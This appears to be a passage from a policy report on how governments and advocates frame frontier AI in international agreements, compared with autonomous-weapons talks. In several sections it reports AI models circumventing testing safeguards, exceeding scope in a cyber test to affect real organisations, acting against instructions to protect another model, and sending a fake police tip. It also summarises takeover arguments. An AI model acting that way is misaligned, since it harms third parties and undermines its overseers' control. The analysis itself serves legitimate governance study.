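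Public opinion can influence negotiators through elections, parliaments and the press, but only indirectly. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* reports majorities against lethal autonomous weapons in both the United States (52 percent against, 24 percent for) and Britain (54 percent against, 21 percent for). The American government nevertheless opposes binding rules, and British ministers were still arguing against a treaty in 2024. People who dislike a weapon may not vote on the issue, and governments can reply that their enemies will build it anyway.

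The consensus rule makes the link between public support and a ban even less direct, since a phrase that persuaded the public in Germany or Brazil would not have changed the Russian delegation's instructions in November 2026.

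## How governments describe frontier AI in international talks

In November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva argued about weapons, other officials negotiated about frontier AI. Leaders signed a declaration in Paris, met for a summit in Barbados, and discussed military AI in Shenzhen. As in the weapons talks, governments had to say what the danger was and who had to deal with it.

Most of the governments' texts name misuse, loss of control, or both as dangers. If a criminal tells an AI model to break into a bank's computers, this is misuse, which fits the tool frame. If the developer was only testing the model and it got out of the test by itself and broke in, officials call this loss of control, which comes close to the agent frame. But neither description settles who has the duty. Nobody proposes to fine the model, so in both cases the duty has to fall on companies or governments.

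### The summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England, in November 2023. They warned of substantial risks from "intentional misuse" and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said companies developing frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, but did not set specific requirements for those companies.

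The language became more vivid at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU warned that a model might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Few later texts contain a firmer promise, but each company sets its own threshold and no court can enforce the promise.

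France changed the focus when it hosted the next summit in February 2025. About sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement on access to AI, jobs and energy use, which did not discuss systems escaping control. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Governments rarely cite a text's content as their reason for refusing it, so this is useful evidence that content can matter. However, Britain objected to the statement's omissions and did not dispute how it described AI.

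More than eighty countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk. Neither can impose duties, and both deal only with non-military AI. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while 117 states voted in favour.

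At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

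The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build the systems, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes his warning that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". The American commentary on weapons makes nearly the same point, that a machine cannot relieve its user of blame. But Guterres drew the opposite conclusion, and repeated his call for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons three days after the Geneva conference had agreed only to "elaborate" one.

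His call is not binding. The Barbados summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

### China and the United States

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks developers to always keep AI under human control. It also warns against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and against governments using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. A 2025 action plan proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in China. These are one government's proposals, so they create no obligations, even for China.

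In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow statement is the clearest position the two countries share. Both leaders were concerned that a machine would take over a human decision. The two states are responsible for keeping humans in control, but they did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections of their command systems. The statement was easier to agree on than limits on drones because neither side had to give up anything it was known to have.

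Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both governments said they agreed at a summit in Washington that week to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, each side would have to decide for itself whether to use the channel.

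Xi and Trump described AI differently. According to China's account of the talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The account also kept the phrase about human control. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

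Yet the White House announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Campaigners use this term for a future machine that could overpower humanity, but Trump uses it as praise. He chose it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Anyone negotiating a ban on "superintelligence" with his administration will first have to clarify that the ban does not cover chatbots.

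Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding about military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

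In Treasury Secretary Bessent's sentence, the machine makes the decisions, a description that American lawyers reject in Geneva. He gave the interview on the Friday when delegates there were weakening the mandate on autonomous weapons. The difference between his language and the delegation's suggests that the choice between agent and tool language does not reflect a settled American view of the technology. His version may have been acceptable because of the word "major". When a loitering munition selects a single radar to attack, that is probably not a major military action, so the understanding between Trump and Xi need not restrict it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

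At home, the Trump administration has preferred promises from companies. In September, Trump and several top executives reached an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which combines the agent and control frames. As evidence of danger, the leaders cite models that have been "circumventing testing safeguards", taking advantage of security flaws and getting into real systems without permission. The models are the subject of all three verbs, and no human wrongdoer appears. As a remedy, the leaders say AI "must remain under human direction, oversight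 and control".

The leaders then ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The leaders do not specify who would make testing mandatory, although the signatories could pass domestic laws requiring it. By the next day, the list had grown to 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China were not on the original list.

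The Paris Call of 9 November goes into more detail. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which covers both dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Companies signed alongside governments, and each group has its own tasks:

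- Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use.
- Policymakers recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, and commit to safe channels for whistleblowers.
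- Everyone commits to sharing information about serious incidents, including failures of control.

The shutdown promise covers only operations the developer controls. Anthropic runs its models on computers it owns or rents, so it can switch them off. Mistral AI has published the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of some of its models, so anyone can run a copy, and Mistral cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The signatories also acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, so they knew about this problem, but developers promise nothing specific about safeguard removal.

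Published copies of the Paris call differ in their signatories and slightly in their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the text as open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, published the following day, lists nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

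The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same criticism applies to every text in this table, since none is legally binding.

| Text | Danger | Who should act | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Mainly developers | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
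| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Governments and developers | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | The companies | 16 companies at first |
| Lima, 2024 | Loss of human control over nuclear weapons | The two states | The US and China |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Unequal access; effects on jobs and energy | Mainly governments | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US |
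| New Delhi, 2026 | Mainly unequal access | Mainly governments | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Systems that get round safeguards | Companies, governments, UN members | 20 countries and the European Commission at first; neither the US nor China |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI incidents", not yet defined | The two states | The US and China |
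| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Developers and policymakers | 9 states and 9 companies by 10 November; neither the US nor China |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military action without human involvement | The two states | The US and China, by the American account |

The one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers AI in general, with no special rules for frontier models, and excludes national defence. It mainly addresses the risk that governments and companies could use AI in ways that damage human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it places duties on the states that ratify it.

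### Proposals to stop superintelligence

Advocates have framed AI more consistently than governments have, partly because they do not have to agree with their opponents. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories fear that people will lose their jobs, freedom and control, and possibly that humanity will die out. They include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

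Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it is this:

1. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot choose precisely what a system will end up pursuing.
2. A system much more capable than people will probably pursue something other than human welfare.
3. It will be able to get what it pursues, and people will be in its way or made of useful material.
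4. So nobody should build one until engineers know how to control what it pursues.

This is the purest form of the agent frame, since it doesn't require anyone to misuse the machine. Critics dispute the second step most. They argue that training has so far produced systems that mostly do as people ask, and that developers can correct the failures they see. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers cannot learn by trial and error from a system capable of killing everyone.

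Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the argument into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, less than some companies were already using in 2023, and would have states monitor even fairly small clusters of advanced chips. The duties fall on states, and inspectors would count chips and calculations. The machine's goals are the reason for the treaty but hardly matter to its enforcement. The case for a treaty can evidently describe AI as an agent while the treaty's articles use ordinary arms control language.

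### The case for tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants to stop superintelligence, but gives equal weight to what people should build instead. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes the dangerous kind of AI as one that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent but narrow and passive. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre calls systems that don't have all three properties to a high degree "tool AI", and thinks they could provide most of the benefits people want, such as new medicines.

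He would cap the computing power used to train a model at about 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty, and cap how fast a system may run. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, while tools would get lighter treatment. A company could still sell an autonomous general assistant within these caps, but it would have to pay for any harm the assistant caused.

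Aguirre's proposal faces the same difficulty as limits on autonomous drones, because autonomy is often the easiest of the three properties to add. A general model that only answers questions becomes an agent when somebody connects it to a browser and lets it keep working towards a goal, and inspecting the model cannot rule that out. The caps partly address this difficulty because they apply whether or not anyone has added autonomy, but they need revising whenever engineers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power.

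In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Aguirre welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination in their September 2026 speeches, but he found the speeches too vague and wanted practical solutions. His institute also promotes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which uses the control frame, with language about keeping humans in charge. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed it. The prohibition statement attracted an equally unlikely mixture of people, so this broad support does not clearly favour the control frame.

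### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Companies have to turn an invention into products, and then workers, managers and regulators have to adjust.

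They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people decide whether a system may move money or run a power station, however clever it is. People can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install circuit breakers, as engineers do with other hazardous systems. They expect businesses to want such controls, and point to driverless cars, where companies with poor safety records have struggled. That example may not apply to international rivalry, because no regulator can suspend an army that gives its software too many permissions, the way a city can take a careless car company off its streets.

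Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to rely on the model to prevent misuse by refusing requests. A request for a persuasive email to a customer looks the same whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster. An email provider that sees the same message going to a million strangers is better placed to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose treaties and licences designed to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' safeguards.

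Aguirre and the Princeton scientists Narayanan and Kapoor therefore use the word "tool" to support opposite policies. Aguirre argues that AI will remain a tool only if governments forbid companies to build anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is already a tool, so governments should strengthen society's defences and leave the technology largely available. Negotiators therefore learn very little about which agreements a government will sign from hearing it call AI a tool.

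### Whether the frame predicts the commitment

None of the ten texts in the table is binding, so they show no link between how a text frames AI and its legal force. The Council of Europe's treaty binds the states that ratify it and concentrates on human conduct, but one treaty cannot establish that treating AI as an instrument makes binding law easier. Agreement may also have been easier because the treaty left out military matters and came from an organisation that regularly writes treaties.

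Texts that mention loss of control tend to call for specific measures (testing, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms), while the two summit declarations that concentrate on access do not. This pattern is weak. Governments that worry about losing control of AI systems would want testing whatever words they chose, so the worry probably explains both the words and the promises. The texts are also not independent, since the Paris Call cites the Call for Control and five of its nine state signatories signed both.

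No theory based on framing explains US positions well. The United States signed texts about loss of control under Biden in 2023 and 2024, refused a text about access under Trump in 2025, and endorsed another text about access a year later. The change of president explains the refusal better than the wording does, but it cannot explain the later endorsement. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is evidence against the idea that agent language deters great powers from signing, although the declaration placed no obligations on their armed forces.

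Turkey's behaviour in September 2026 suggests a simpler explanation, that a government's position depends on whom the rules would affect. On 4 September, its delegate in Geneva opposed any move from the Group's text towards binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 21 September, its foreign minister endorsed the Call for Control, which proposes mandatory tests and a possible international institution. Both texts were about human control, but the Geneva text concerned Turkey's own weapons, while the Call's tests would fall mainly on companies in the United States and China.

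## Which lessons carry over from weapons to frontier AI

If governments judge a rule mainly by whom it would affect, a better description of AI will not persuade a state whose companies the rule would burden. But a poor description can still make a rule useless to the states that want it. For example, Britain's old definition of an autonomous weapon covered no weapon that existed. Negotiators on frontier AI can learn from such drafting mistakes if AI resembles weapons in the respects that matter.

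In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 ways of describing AI and notes what each emphasises to policymakers. "Agent" raises questions about goals, incentives and whether someone who delegates a task will get what they wanted, while "tool" raises questions about reliability and engineering. "Frontier" is also a metaphor, and suggests danger and opportunity in a place with little law.

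Maas also describes a case where agent and tool language influenced research. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and official philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with", while the United States later spent a billion dollars on a programme to build "machines that think". But official ideology backed the Soviet description, and no metaphor in a UN working paper has that backing. Maas's other evidence suggests smaller effects. In a 2011 study, people who read that crime was a "virus" emphasised public health measures more than people who read that it was a "beast", but most in both groups still preferred law and order.

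### How frontier AI differs from weapons

A state can ban a weapon without depriving civilians of anything they use. Frontier AI has so many uses that *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) compares it to electricity rather than to a specific tool or weapon. A treaty therefore has to single out particular uses, abilities or ways of operating. Campaigners would also find it hard to stigmatise something that people use at work every day.

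Armies order and control their weapons, whereas private companies decide which AI models to train and release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed some releases and paused some training, though neither is stopping. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore regulate decisions that companies now make themselves. This makes agreement easier in one way, because a government can regulate companies without weakening its own army, unless the army relies on the same models.

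Autonomous weapons already lack the characteristic injury that helped campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers. The harm from frontier AI could be even more varied, from an emptied bank account to a power cut or an epidemic. Investigators may also be unable to tell that AI was involved.

Harm from frontier AI may also come from the system's own conduct. A drone that hits the wrong lorry is still doing the kind of thing its user launched it to do, but an AI model given an ordinary office task might do something harmful that nobody who assigned the task had considered. Agent language therefore describes some of the dangers of frontier AI more accurately than it describes most weapons.

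### Whether the danger is hypothetical

In 2016, France could dismiss autonomous weapons as future systems partly because people imagined them as much more human than any existing weapon. A government that does not want rules on frontier AI can similarly dismiss warnings about machines with their own aims. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) already lists "hype" as one of the meanings of "frontier AI".

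This response is weaker than it was in 2016, because AI systems now work on long tasks by themselves. The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still do worse than people on work that requires judgement.

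Some systems have also exceeded the limits people set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models taking unintended actions on real websites, sometimes by working around a restriction, though the company says the known cases had minimal impact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test of hacking skills in which a model asked to retrieve data from a simulated network went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

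A system that goes too far in pursuing an assigned goal is different from one that adopts a goal of its own. There is some evidence of systems adopting their own goals, but much of it comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to test for this. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

People also contributed to some of the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left one test environment connected to the internet. An official who prefers the tool frame could correctly call that careless testing.

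A sceptical government can therefore switch from denying that such systems exist to arguing that they have done little damage, which is harder to refute because the known damage has mostly been small. The experience of the weapons talks is still a good reason to avoid talk of machines that want to take over, but not to avoid saying that a model got around a restriction, since developers have recorded this.

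### Definitions that cover nothing until too late

AI models still do worse than people on work requiring judgement, so they do not meet the definition in the proposed ban on superintelligence. A government could promise never to build superintelligence and leave every existing model unregulated, much as Britain once renounced autonomous weapons without giving any up. Politicians may be prone to this mistake. Maas cites research showing that policymakers are more likely than AI researchers to define AI by human-like performance rather than technical functions, which could direct policymakers' attention to future threats.

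Campaigners want to stop anyone from ever building superintelligence, so it's not a flaw that their definition covers nothing yet. States banned blinding lasers when hardly any army had them. But a ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce. Inspectors could find a finished laser in a warehouse and have it destroyed, while people who fear superintelligence think it might be too late to act once a system meets the definition. An effective rule has to stop developers earlier, at a measurable point.

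Most governments that have set thresholds for regulating frontier AI have based them on computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to anyone who exceeds a fixed value. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations in training, and President Biden's executive order, which his successor revoked, set it at 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that regulators can use such a threshold to require an audit before training starts, and that only a few companies are large enough to reach it.

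But computing power only approximates what regulators care about, and the approximation can get worse over time. Maas calls this "governance misspecification". American export controls in the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if the technology would hardly change. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but its drafters did not anticipate a Soviet system that could position such weapons in space without technically putting them in orbit.

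Thresholds for AI face the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally capable one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is below Biden's threshold.

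*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other ways developers can get below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and letting a model compute for longer when it is in use. None of the regimes it reviews places obligations on computing done while a model is in use.

Regulators could instead measure ability directly. For example, a treaty might cover any model with a time horizon above forty hours. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that equal steps on this scale do not represent equal progress. Going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

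The measurements are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at forty hours might then really be at 17 or 92. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, that error amounts to only about four months of progress:

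3.6 × log₂ 2.3 ≈ 4.3

States could therefore use a threshold of this kind to decide roughly when to act, but a company whose model narrowly exceeded it would have good grounds to dispute the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Another option is to define frontier AI by comparing models with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. The companies' commitments at Seoul likewise covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A relative definition always covers some models, which is a clear advantage over "superintelligence". But it depends on how a model ranks rather than how dangerous it is. Under a one-year cutoff, a model thirteen months behind the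 leader would be exempt even if it could help someone start an epidemic.

The experience with weapons carries over to frontier AI, and negotiators can apply it without dropping the word "superintelligence". They can use the word to explain what they fear, and a measurable quantity to specify who must act and when, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already does. Somebody would have to keep the number up to date, though, and if every change needed consensus, a single government could block an update.

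### Duties when a system acts against instructions

The parties in Geneva agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024), international relations scholar Toni Erskine gives reasons for this that apply well beyond weapons. Erskine uses "moral agent" to mean anyone we can reasonably expect to meet a duty and blame for failing to. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on them. Most adults can do this, and so can organisations such as states and companies, which have procedures for making decisions and learning from mistakes.

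Organisations can be moral agents, so a moral agent does not have to be human, and a machine might become one someday. It would need what Erskine calls "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act for its own reasons. In 2024, she thought no machine had this ability.

A model that works around a restriction to finish its task does not pass Erskine's test, because it can choose its own means without being able to reconsider the goal. The behaviour in Anthropic's scenarios comes closer. Her test is harder to apply to trained systems than to programmed ones, because a trained system has no list of rules to revise. Even a machine that passed might be poorly suited to holding duties. Erskine points out that it would feel no pain and have no wish to be accepted in a community, so it would lack many of the motives people have for restraint.

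She is more worried about what she calls "misplaced responsibility", in which people treat a tool as a moral agent and feel less answerable for what they do with it. In her view, working with a machine adds to a person's responsibility, because the person can foresee and do more. By this reasoning, the companies with the most capable models have the heaviest duties.

Negotiators can also use Erskine's account to check whether a draft assigns duties to bodies that can hold them. She argues that the "international community" and informal groups such as the G7 cannot hold duties, because they have no formal procedure for deciding and acting as one body. A declaration that the international community will keep AI under control therefore assigns that duty to no one. To assign it, the declaration would have to name states, companies or an organisation with the power to act.

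In practice, the United States has placed duties on companies. After Anthropic's October report, US officials said that AI firms must fix security incidents involving their models and notify the people affected (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

Placing duties on companies may not be enough when a system acts against instructions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model to sort out her accounts, and it breaks into a supplier's computer to find a missing invoice. She did not ask for this or expect it, and the developer had told the model never to do such things and had tested it carefully. If the law requires a guilty mind, there may be nobody to punish, as with the farmer killed by a drone.

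Duties can still help if they require a company to test the model, limit what it can reach, monitor it and be able to stop it. An inspector can establish before anyone comes to harm that a company neglected these precautions. Strict liability could then entitle the supplier to compensation even if the company did everything right.

In *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, Burke recalls a stricter rule from IBM in 1979, that a computer should not make decisions because nobody can hold it responsible. Burke thinks this boundary needs redrawing for systems that pursue goals. Taken literally, IBM's rule would prohibit most of the work that companies now sell AI agents to do.

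The Geneva principle is right about who should hold the duties, but for frontier AI many of them have to apply before release, and some during training, because the developer may be unable to carry them out later. After a bad drone strike, an army can discipline the officer and ground the other drones. But if a model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, ordering the developer to shut it down may achieve nothing, and the harm could exceed anything the company could pay for.

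### What the word "control" postpones

People can support the same policy for different reasons, which legal scholars call an "incompletely theorized agreement". Maas notes that an ambiguous term can make such agreement easier because each side can read its own meaning into it. The term "human control" has had this effect in both sets of talks.

An ambiguous text can also end up replacing the agreement it was meant to prepare. Richard Moyes of Article 36 considered the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction useful only as a "placeholder" for more substantial work. He also noticed that France and Germany, which had said they would work for a political declaration, had presented the same eleven principles as one. The two governments could then claim to have kept their word.

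The best argument for accepting an incomplete text is that states may fill in the gaps later. States in Geneva partly did this, and by December 2025 the rolling text included limits on targets, duration and area. On frontier AI, governments could start reporting incidents to each other now and use what they learn to decide what control requires.

But it took six years to get from the principles to that version of the rolling text, and frontier AI is changing faster than weapons. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double almost seven times in the two years the Geneva Group has left, from a working week to about two working years. The trend may not last that long. If it does, states that postpone the details will be defining control for systems very different from the ones they were worried about when they signed.

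The details are also harder to specify. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents to the limits in the Geneva text are limits on how long it works without review, which computers it can reach, and what it may change or spend. Stan reports, for example, that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests. This resembles firing a ship's automatic gun only over an empty sea, because it reduces the danger without making the machine more reliable. But customers often want a model that can reach the internet and their files, so a rule for general use could not just ban that access. A general-purpose technology has far more uses than a gun, and states would need different limits for different uses.

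### One treaty clause in three frames

The following drafts are an invented illustration. Suppose that states want to prevent AI systems from breaking into other people's computers. They could write the clause in any of these ways:

- Agent frame: "No state shall permit the development of an AI system that can decide to enter a computer network without permission."
- Tool frame: "Each state shall punish anyone who uses an AI system to enter a computer network without permission."
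- Control frame: "Each state shall ensure that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations have them independently tested, limit the networks they can reach, and can stop them at any time."

| | Agent frame | Tool frame | Control frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Systems that can "decide" to break in, which might mean every capable model or none | Deliberate misuse with any model | Large models, whether or not anyone misuses them |
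| Who is responsible | States, which must stop developers | The user | Developers, under the supervision of states |
| How to verify it | Tests can reveal that a model breaks in, but cannot prove that it never will | Police investigate after a break-in | Inspectors check computing power and test reports; limits on models in use are harder to check |
| Likely objection | Machines do not decide anything, or the danger is hypothetical | Existing laws already forbid hacking | Inspections expose trade secrets, and smaller models escape |

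A criminal who orders a model to rob a bank clearly violates the tool clause. He may fall outside the agent clause, because the developer's lawyers can argue he made the decision and the model carried it out. The control clause doesn't mention him, though its tests and limits might make his crime harder.

The results change if a model breaks into the shopkeeper's supplier without anyone telling it to. The tool clause does not apply, because nobody used the model for that purpose. The agent clause seems to fit, but a court would first have to settle whether the model "decided", and Britain's experience suggests that governments could argue about that word for years. The control clause applies whether or not the model "decided", but only if the model is large enough, so it would not cover a small fine-tuned model running on the shopkeeper's own computer.

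Negotiators could keep the tool clause for criminals and broaden the control clause: "Each state shall require anyone who develops or operates an AI system to take reasonable precautions against its entering a network without permission, whether or not anyone instructed it to." Independent tests could remain compulsory only above the threshold, so the shopkeeper would not have to commission one. Like the Geneva text, this clause would treat the machine as acting but place the duties on people, and nobody would have to prove what the machine intended. States would still have to agree on which precautions are reasonable. Even if they did, the United States and China might object, because many of the companies facing the compulsory tests would be theirs.
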